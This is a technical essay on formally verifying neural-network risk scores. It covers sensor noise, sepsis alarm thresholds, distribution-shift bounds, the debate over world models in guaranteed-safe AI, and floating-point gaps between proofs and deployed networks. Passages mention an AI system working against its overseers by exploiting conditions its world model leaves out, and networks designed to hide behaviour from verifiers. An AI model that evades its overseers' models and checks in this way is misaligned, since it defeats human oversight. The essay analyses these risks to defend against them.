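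| Real cameras, full vision program | 21.4% | 17.9% | 28.2% | 67.0% |

The risk score was the most accurate of the three methods with true values, but less accurate than the plain distance rule with raw data from real cameras. Someone comparing the methods only on noise-free data would have picked the wrong one for the unfiltered device. The simulated cameras in the third row have no noise, yet accuracy is 20 points lower than with true values, because the vision program makes mistakes when it groups points into objects and tracks them. Assuming perfect sensors is therefore different from assuming perfect inputs to the risk model whenever another program processes the data in between.

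However, the drop from 66.4% to 21.4% probably overstates the effect of noise, because about 26% of the objects in the simulated scenes required a warning, compared with only 2% in the real scenes. For every 100 objects, a detector that catches every dangerous object and wrongly warns about 5% of the harmless ones would have an accuracy of 26 / (26 + 3.7) = 88% in the simulated mix and 2 / (2 + 4.9) = 29% in the real one, even if the noise were the same.

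A controlled test avoids this problem. Tourki and colleagues took the true positions from the simulator, added Gaussian noise of increasing size, and repeated each test 30 times. All three methods got worse, and the risk score lost accuracy fastest. However, the risk score was the most robust of the three when the tracker swapped the identities of two objects, so robustness to one fault doesn't imply robustness to another, even for the same device.

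Position errors probably matter so much partly because NOA estimates velocity by comparing an object's position in two successive frames, and its cameras record 15 frames a second. Without smoothing, an error of 5 cm in one frame changes the estimated velocity by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 metres a second. The predicted position three seconds ahead is then wrong by 2.25 metres, while the warning is meant for objects that will come within one metre. A noise box with a single ε for all inputs would miss this, because a small error in the position input causes a large error in the velocity input.

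Waiting for several warnings in a row before alerting the user raised accuracy from 28.5% to 59.6% when people outlined the objects by hand, but only from 21.4% to 23.6% with the full vision program, whose tracking errors persist from frame to frame. Adding a filter that steadies the tracks made the formula's inputs resemble those it was designed for and raised accuracy to 67.0%, compared with 51% for both simpler rules with the same filter.

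### One threshold, four hospital systems

A score can also fail when the readings are accurate. The best evidence comes from hospital alarms for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of medical-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, so an engineer could work out its noise tolerance by hand.

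The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a combined result of 0.65 across outside studies, with almost all the variation between them due to real differences rather than chance. The hospitals in those studies used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research found that at the standard thresholds the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

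In 2022, Epic replaced the model with one that combines many decision trees and that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The score runs from 0 to 100. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

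| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits without sepsis that set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Visits with an alarm that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site and on every measure. But even after the model was tuned at each site, the thresholds differed by a factor of more than two and a half, so the same score did not mean the same thing everywhere. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

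The sensitivity looks worse in the last row of the table. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, so it left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. Counting those patients as missed lowers a sensitivity of 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The blood count condition is easy to overlook in a summary, but it excludes some of the people who fall ill fastest.

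None of these errors is a failure of robustness. Noisy thermometers are not why sepsis scores go wrong in Michigan. Even if a verifier proved that errors in temperature or blood pressure never move a given patient's score across the threshold, the score could still be on the wrong side for that patient.

One cause is that medical records reflect what staff do as well as the patient's condition. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor who suspects sepsis orders extra tests, and a model can learn to respond to the orders. They cite a study of an early Epic model whose AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the study excluded predictions made after the first sign of planned treatment. The same score would mean something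 different at a hospital where staff order tests at different times. The updated model does much better. When Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

The dangerous region is also less definite for a patient than for a room. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that a model's precision and warning time vary substantially with the definition of sepsis. Even with a perfect score, the best threshold would still depend on how many people can be helped. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which flagging people makes them more likely to ask for help. It is best to flag the top 60% when there are 40 places for every 100 people, but only the top 30% when there are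 10, because flagging more people would let those with less need take places from those with more.

The same problem arises if the example network is used in a new building. In a bakery where normal temperatures reach 0.5, the score also reaches 0.5, so τ would have to be at least 0.5. In a cold store, danger might begin when temperature and gas both reach 0.45, which gives a score of 0.4, so τ could be no higher than 0.4. The proof for τ = 0.42 stays true in both buildings, since it concerns rooms between 0.2 and 0.4, but it no longer describes what is normal or dangerous in either.

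### How a small shift can change everything

Can one at least say that a small change in the readings causes a small change in the error rate? Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound with two conditions attached. Let ρ be the average distance by which the readings have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Let L be a limit on how fast the penalty for a wrong output can change as the readings change. Then:

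average penalty after the shift ≤ average penalty before + ρ·L

Besides a known L, the bound requires that a given reading still means the same thing after the shift as before.

For a single sensor, ρ is easy to estimate from two logs of equal length by sorting both and averaging the differences between matching entries. If the laboratory log is 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and the field log is 0.33, 0.34, 0.38, the differences are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, so ρ for these samples is 0.03. This doesn't require knowing the true temperatures.

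Without a limit on L, a small ρ guarantees nothing. Suppose every room is normal and every sensor reads 0.50. The score is 0 for readings up to 0.50, rises linearly to 1 at 0.51, and stays there. With τ = 0.42, no alarm sounds. If every reading then rises by 0.01 while the rooms stay normal, every score becomes 1 and every alarm sounds. The same can happen for any smaller ρ, because the score can rise from 0 to 1 over exactly that distance. If the penalty is the score itself, then L = 1/ρ and the bound is 0 + ρ·(1/ρ) = 1, which equals the penalty in every room after the shift.

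Gokavarapu and colleagues give a different counterexample that violates the other condition. Their score is 0 for every input, so it isn't sensitive to changes in the readings. The readings shift by a small amount ρ while the correct output changes from 0 to 1 in every case, so the error rate rises from 0 to 100%. A stuck sensor creates the same problem for an alarm, and no property of the network can make up for the missing information.

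Applying the bound to an alarm takes one more step, because an alarm either sounds or doesn't. The penalty jumps at τ, and no finite L covers a jump. A designer can replace it with a stricter penalty that starts at a score of 0.30 and rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.42. In the normal region with accurate sensors, the example network's score never exceeds 0.30, so the average penalty is 0. The penalty rises by 1/0.12 for each unit of score, and the score by at most 2 for each unit of error in the readings, so L = 2/0.12 = 1/0.06. For normal rooms, where the correct output is always silence, this gives:

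false-alarm rate ≤ ρ / 0.06

An average shift of only 0.006 could therefore produce false alarms in up to 10% of readings. This would happen if one temperature reading in ten came from a room at 0.4 and was slightly more than 0.06 too high, while all the others were exact. If every reading were 0.006 too high instead, the average shift would be the same but there would be no false alarms. A field log that reports only the average error therefore omits what matters most for a fixed threshold, which is how often errors are large enough to push a reading across it.

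### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

A checked set can also be so large that it includes inputs on which the "wrong" output is reasonable, and a good network then fails the check. Afzal and colleagues measured how often this happens with images. For example, a verifier might change a handwritten 0 within the permitted ε until it looks like a 6. If the network then calls it a 6, an expert would not call that an error.

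They ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the verification competition, using 1,000 images each of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Because nobody could inspect thousands of counterexamples, they used a panel of other classifiers in place of the expert. The panel had 9 members for digits and 13 for objects, and any label chosen by about 30% of the members was accepted. They report that 6.9% of the digit counterexamples and 1.95% of the object counterexamples were not genuine. Those figures match one network from each group, while the shares across all the networks in their tables are 5.7% and 3.4%.

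The team then checked the panel's verdicts by hand for those two networks. The panel had excused 48 digit counterexamples, 13 of which were genuine errors, and had counted 647 as errors, 44 of which were excusable. That makes 79 excusable counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4%, though the paper reports 12.86%. The share for objects was 5.7%.

A counterexample that isn't genuine doesn't show that the network is safe, because a genuine one may lie nearby. Afzal and colleagues had the verifier search again, this time only for counterexamples with labels that the panel would reject. For the digit network they checked by hand, this more lenient definition raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307 out of 993 images, so the great majority of failures remained. Strict noise boxes do make some networks fail unfairly, but the effect was small in this experiment.

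For a risk score, the equivalent is a reading that could come from either side of the threshold, such as 0.55 from both sensors once errors reach 0.15. If a verifier returns that reading, the problem is a limit of the sensors, and retraining the network would not help.

### The dispute over world models

Attempts to prove that far more capable AI systems are safe depend on the same kind of assumption, on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guaranteeing safety with a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The guarantee can be a strict proof or a bound on the probability of harm, but either one applies to the real world only if the world model describes it accurately enough.

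Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in the same conditions. They note that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Powerful AI will itself create new situations, they say, so one should assume the inputs will shift. They want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

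Andrew Dickson thinks this only moves the weakness elsewhere. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which is quoted at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dickson argues that such proofs can at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that they would need detailed data about its starting state that nobody can collect. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved properties of its software, but no proof covered the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

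*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the main reply, which is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. It doesn't need the exact starting state, because it allows for every state within its limits. If the observations leave those limits, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system. The paper also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. This is a good argument that rough models can be useful, but, as the paper concedes, nobody has certified how inaccurate the spring approximation can be.

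This answer is right about exactness, and it removes the objection about complete data. But caution has a drawback that is easy to miss in the temperature example. Raising ε can make the assumption behind the example alarm as safe as we like, but above 0.06 the network fails its check, and above 0.15 every possible network fails. A cautious model helps only while it is narrow enough to separate safe actions from harmful ones. This is clearly possible for a fan in a room, but nobody knows whether it is possible for the effect of a chatbot's answer on its readers.

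Another reply is to choose properties that can be proved without modelling much of the world. Hatfield-Dodds's talk also discusses a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines, which some people fear could produce dangerous viruses. Proving that a machine never makes a harmful sequence would require a model of what DNA does in the human body, and nobody is close to having one. But the machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approving authority. The proof would then depend on the hardware, the cryptography and the authority's judgement, which can also fail, but which engineers know how to examine. Such designs answer much of Dickson's objection for machines built from scratch, but little of it for systems meant to act freely in the world.

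Engineering history gives the advocates some support. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. That theory helped without describing every grain of steel. But bridge design rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand. An attacker, or an AI system working against its overseers, would look for the conditions that the model leaves out. Sensor noise doesn't, so the case for trusting a modest, well-measured set is much stronger for an ordinary alarm than for one facing an adversary.

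### What field logs could settle

For a particular alarm, the disagreement is largely empirical, and a log could do much to settle it. At each yearly service, a technician would compare the detector with a reference instrument and record the error, the sensor's age and the site. The log would need to include the detectors that the technician throws away, because otherwise it would cover only the sensors that aged well.

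If 3,000 randomly chosen detectors all fall within the verified set, then with 95% confidence fewer than one in a thousand detectors falls outside it, and the proof covers nearly every detector in service. That result should sway a critic who believes that such sets never match real sensors. If one detector in fifty falls outside, the critic is right about this product, and the designer needs a wider set or a shorter service interval. If the detectors outside the set still gave mostly correct alarms, the set was stricter than necessary, which would support the statistical view.

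Logs can't establish the very small failure probabilities that proofs seem to offer, for the same reason that clean tests can't. Redundancy needs less data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two sensors of different kinds, each with 3,000 checks and no failures, could therefore support a figure near one in a million. The log would also have to show that their failures are independent, by recording how often both sensors were wrong at once, since the same dust or heat can affect both.

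For sepsis, a better test would be for a new group of hospitals to adopt one threshold without adjusting it. If the alarm caught a similar share of cases at each hospital, counting only scores from before staff suspected sepsis, one could reasonably treat the threshold as a property of the disease. The range from 14 to 37 suggests that, for now, the threshold depends on the hospital.

In the wider dispute, the sceptics would have most reason to reconsider if a complex physical system ran for years under deliberate attack and its surroundings always stayed within the limits of its world model. The advocates would have to reconsider if systems with correct proofs repeatedly had accidents outside the modelled conditions, and the monitors failed to switch to the backup in time.

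## Does the proof hold for the software that runs?

Even if every reading lies inside the verified set, the proof may apply to a different network from the one in the detector. Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the detector's chip rounds the result of almost every operation, and the order of operations depends on its hardware and software. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the *implementation gap* and note that most publications on verification assume the guarantee carries over.

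Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Suppose the example network receives readings of 0.46 and 0.3, at the very edge of its noise tolerance. The exact score is 0.42, which does not exceed τ, so the alarm should stay silent. The unit h1 adds three numbers, and in 32-bit arithmetic their order decides the outcome:

| Order of the sum in h1 | h1 | h2 | Score | Outcome |
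|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2) − 0.5 | 0.2599999905 | 0.1599999964 | 0.4199999869 | No alarm |
| (x1 − 0.5) + x2 | 0.2600000203 | 0.1599999964 | 0.4200000167 | Alarm |

The threshold itself becomes 0.4199999869 in this format, so the first score equals it and the second exceeds it.

The two scores differ by 0.00000003. The noise-free property has a margin of 0.12, four million times that difference, so changing the order of additions could not break it. Rounding matters when the proved bound is almost equal to τ, as it is here.

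Rounding can also matter when large numbers cancel. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives the correct result, 1. An error of 1 is more than twice τ.

An engineer often can't tell in what order a detector will perform its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that parallel processors split up sums in varying ways, and that some software picks its algorithm based on the workload and may merge layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record the order of operations.

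### Soundness for the ideal network and for the deployed one

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Szász et al. proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it would still be checking the ideal network rather than the deployed one.

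Researchers tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, DeepPoly and tools based on zonotopes or mixed-integer programming. They altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Some versions behaved differently when processing ten images at once instead of one.

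None of the ten configurations was practically sound. All ten missed the dependence on precision. Of the three cases that depended on order, all ten handled the easiest and four handled the middle one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four successes to luck. None handled the hardest case, though the network in that case behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried.

The team designed these networks to mislead, so the results show what can happen but not how often it happens by accident. A company that trains its own risk score has little reason to worry about such a design, but one that buys a trained network from a supplier has more, because a valid proof about the ideal network would not reveal the hidden behaviour.

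### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2025 verification competition ran into rounding problems without any attacker. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, breaking the property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The table shows the number of wrong results, including missing counterexamples.

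| Verifier | Strict | With a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raises the error counts because a reported proof is marked wrong whenever a counterexample to the same property is accepted. SobolBox, which bases its "proofs" on a search, has by far the most errors.

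In 2026 the organisers replayed every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. The organisers admit that a fixed environment makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

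Verifiers can also have bugs. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this because he knows in advance which of its 100 properties are true. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one.

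*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a harder test because its counterexamples are designed to escape the usual quick searches. Its 26 networks were trained to give wrong outputs at 206 chosen inputs and robust, correct outputs almost everywhere else. The 2025 competition used 50 problems of this kind, all with false properties. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50.

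Rounding probably also contributed to those 30 false proofs. The strict scoring did not penalise them, apparently because the counterexamples fell just short of a violation when the organisers replayed them. Allowing a tolerance of a millionth raised the two tools' error counts by exactly 12 and 18. In 2026, with a new set that included some true properties, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. This was α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the main part of the competition, where it solved 3,164 problems. That low error rate is reassuring, but it includes only the errors that someone noticed.

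A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers, different tools from those in the neural network competition. They wrote 912 test programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

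One of their examples shows how rounding can break monotonicity. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a slightly stronger signal gets a slightly lower score.

### Proofs about the wrong region

Sensors measure in physical units, but networks usually receive scaled numbers, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. An engineer thinks about a room at 40 °C, but the verifier receives a range such as 0.2 to 0.4, so someone has to convert between them.

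Suppose the normal region is 20 to 40 °C, and the engineer assumes that the software divides the temperature by 100. The verifier then proves the threshold property for temperature inputs from 0.2 to 0.4. If the software divides by 80 instead, the proof is still correct for those inputs, but they correspond to 16 to 32 °C. A normal room at 40 °C reaches the network as 0.5, as it would with a gain error of 1.25, and the alarm sounds. The verifier reports no counterexample because the scaling formula is not part of its input. The same can happen at the output if the software rescales the score before comparing it with τ.

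Yes-or-no inputs cause a milder problem. If 0 means that a door is closed and 1 that it is open, engineers often let the verifier cover everything in between, including meaningless values like 0.97. A proof still covers both real cases, but a counterexample may rely on a value that can't occur. Checking each combination of inputs separately avoids this, but ten such inputs require 1,024 checks.

The Vehicle language lets engineers state the property in physical units together with the scaling formula, and it generates the verifier's query automatically. For simple scaling, engineers can instead add the formula to the network as an extra first layer, like the sensor models for gain and brightness. In both cases, the engineer still has to copy the formula from the software that runs, not from memory.

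The verifier may also receive a faulty copy of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to the ONNX format as largely manual and unverified. The format's documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Running the original and the copy on the same inputs will catch gross mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the two match on every input.

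### Proofs about one set of weights

Retraining replaces the network, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose that after retraining, the example network computes h1 + 1.5·h2 instead of h1 + h2. With accurate sensors, the highest score in the normal region is 0.4 and the lowest in the dangerous region is still 0.9, so every decision in both regions is the same as before, and tests with accurate readings from those regions would not reveal the change. But with noise, the highest normal score becomes 0.4 + 3ε, and the noise tolerance falls from 0.06 to less than 0.007.

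Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this varies in practice. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to spot frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each task, the networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove that the decision stayed the same under any noise of up to ε. They used the same 100 test images for all ten networks in a task.

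| Task | ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points for digits and 0.198 for frost. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a fixed accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together and makes the contrast with the variation in proofs less striking. The digit proofs still varied widely, with a gap of up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Some of that variation may reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than how robust it is, since a proof that runs out of time counts as a failure.

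The evidence from the frost images is weaker. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and only the 11.8 points at the largest ε is clearly more than that. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves. Across seeds, the correlation between results on the two halves was at least 0.96 for digits but as low as 0.31 for frost.

They conclude that picking the most robust seed is unsound, because it may not be the most robust on new images. That objection is fair when the proofs cover only inputs close to 100 images. It doesn't apply to a threshold property proved for a whole operating region, because the proof already covers every input in that region. A designer of a small risk score could therefore reasonably train ten networks and keep the one with the largest noise tolerance.

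Training a model again with the same random seed does not guarantee the same weights. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%. The proof therefore has to cover the specific file of weights rather than the training procedure that produced it.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest protection against rounding is a safety margin below τ. Proving that the score is at most 0.4199 instead of 0.42 lowers the example network's noise tolerance from 0.06 to 0.05995, which no sensor engineer would notice. To choose the margin for a larger network, one can use a standard result of numerical analysis. Adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about:

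(n − 1) · u · S

Here S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values, and u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit arithmetic. For h1 at the readings above, the limit is about 0.00000015. For a unit with 500 inputs and S = 50, it is 0.0015, and later layers multiply that error by their weights. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact worst order is NP-hard, but a safety margin doesn't have to be exact. The formula assumes that the software adds these numbers, which some fast convolution algorithms don't do.

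Outward rounding gives tighter limits. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can't make a bound too optimistic. According to Szász and colleagues, the bounds also hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. The detector must then always compute in one known order, which usually means giving up some parallel processing. This slows a network with a few hundred units only slightly, but it slows a camera system a lot.

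A third option is to run the network on whole numbers, often with 8 bits each. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits the format, but the rounding is much coarser. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, a reading can be off by about 0.002, which changes the example network's score by up to 0.004. A proof about the original network does not automatically cover this quantised version. Tools like α,β-CROWN and Marabou represent networks with real numbers, so verifying the quantised version directly requires other methods, such as integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits.

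Proof certificates protect against bugs in the verifier. A bare "proved" is much harder to check than a counterexample, so the verifier also records its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. When both units of the example network are on, a violation requires 2·x1 > 0.92, while the normal region requires x1 ≤ 0.4. The certificate for this case is the number 2, because multiplying x1 ≤ 0.4 by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 0.8, which contradicts the first condition. A full certificate needs an entry like this for every case the verifier closed, so it grows with the number of splits.

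Marabou can produce such certificates. Its original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. A later checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a longer-term goal. Until then, running a second verifier is an easy substitute, though two tools that use the same linear bounds may share a mistake. Neither remedy closes the implementation gap, because both apply to the ideal network, not the software that runs.

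The last remedy is to repeat the verification after every change to the weights, the scaling, the number format or the threshold. The rounding margin also needs rechecking when the chip or software library changes. For a network like those in ACAS Xu, the verification takes minutes and can run automatically before each release. For the wildfire detector, the blur queries alone took about 6,200 hours of computing, so its designers would have good reason to retrain it rarely.

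### How large these errors are beside sensor error

The table compares the size of these errors on the example network, in a room at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3.

| Source of error | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| 32-bit rounding | Less than 0.0000001 |
| Readings rounded to 8 bits | Up to 0.004 |
| Temperature noise of one standard deviation (0.02) | 0.04 |
| Temperature bias of 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Dividing by 80 instead of 100 | 0.2 |

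Ordinary sensor noise changes the score at least 400,000 times as much as rounding does. An engineer with a small network, moderate weights and a margin of 0.0001 can ignore the order of additions and spend the time on calibration. The wrong scaling factor does as much harm as a badly biased sensor, and it affects every detector that runs the same software. Retraining isn't in the table because it changes how strongly the network responds to all the other errors.

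Numerical errors can be larger than this. Manino and colleagues recall that mistakes in converting between number types contributed to the loss of a $370 million rocket and to soldiers' deaths when an air-defence missile system failed. In a neural network, large weights that nearly cancel are the warning sign, and an engineer can check for them by calculating S for each unit.
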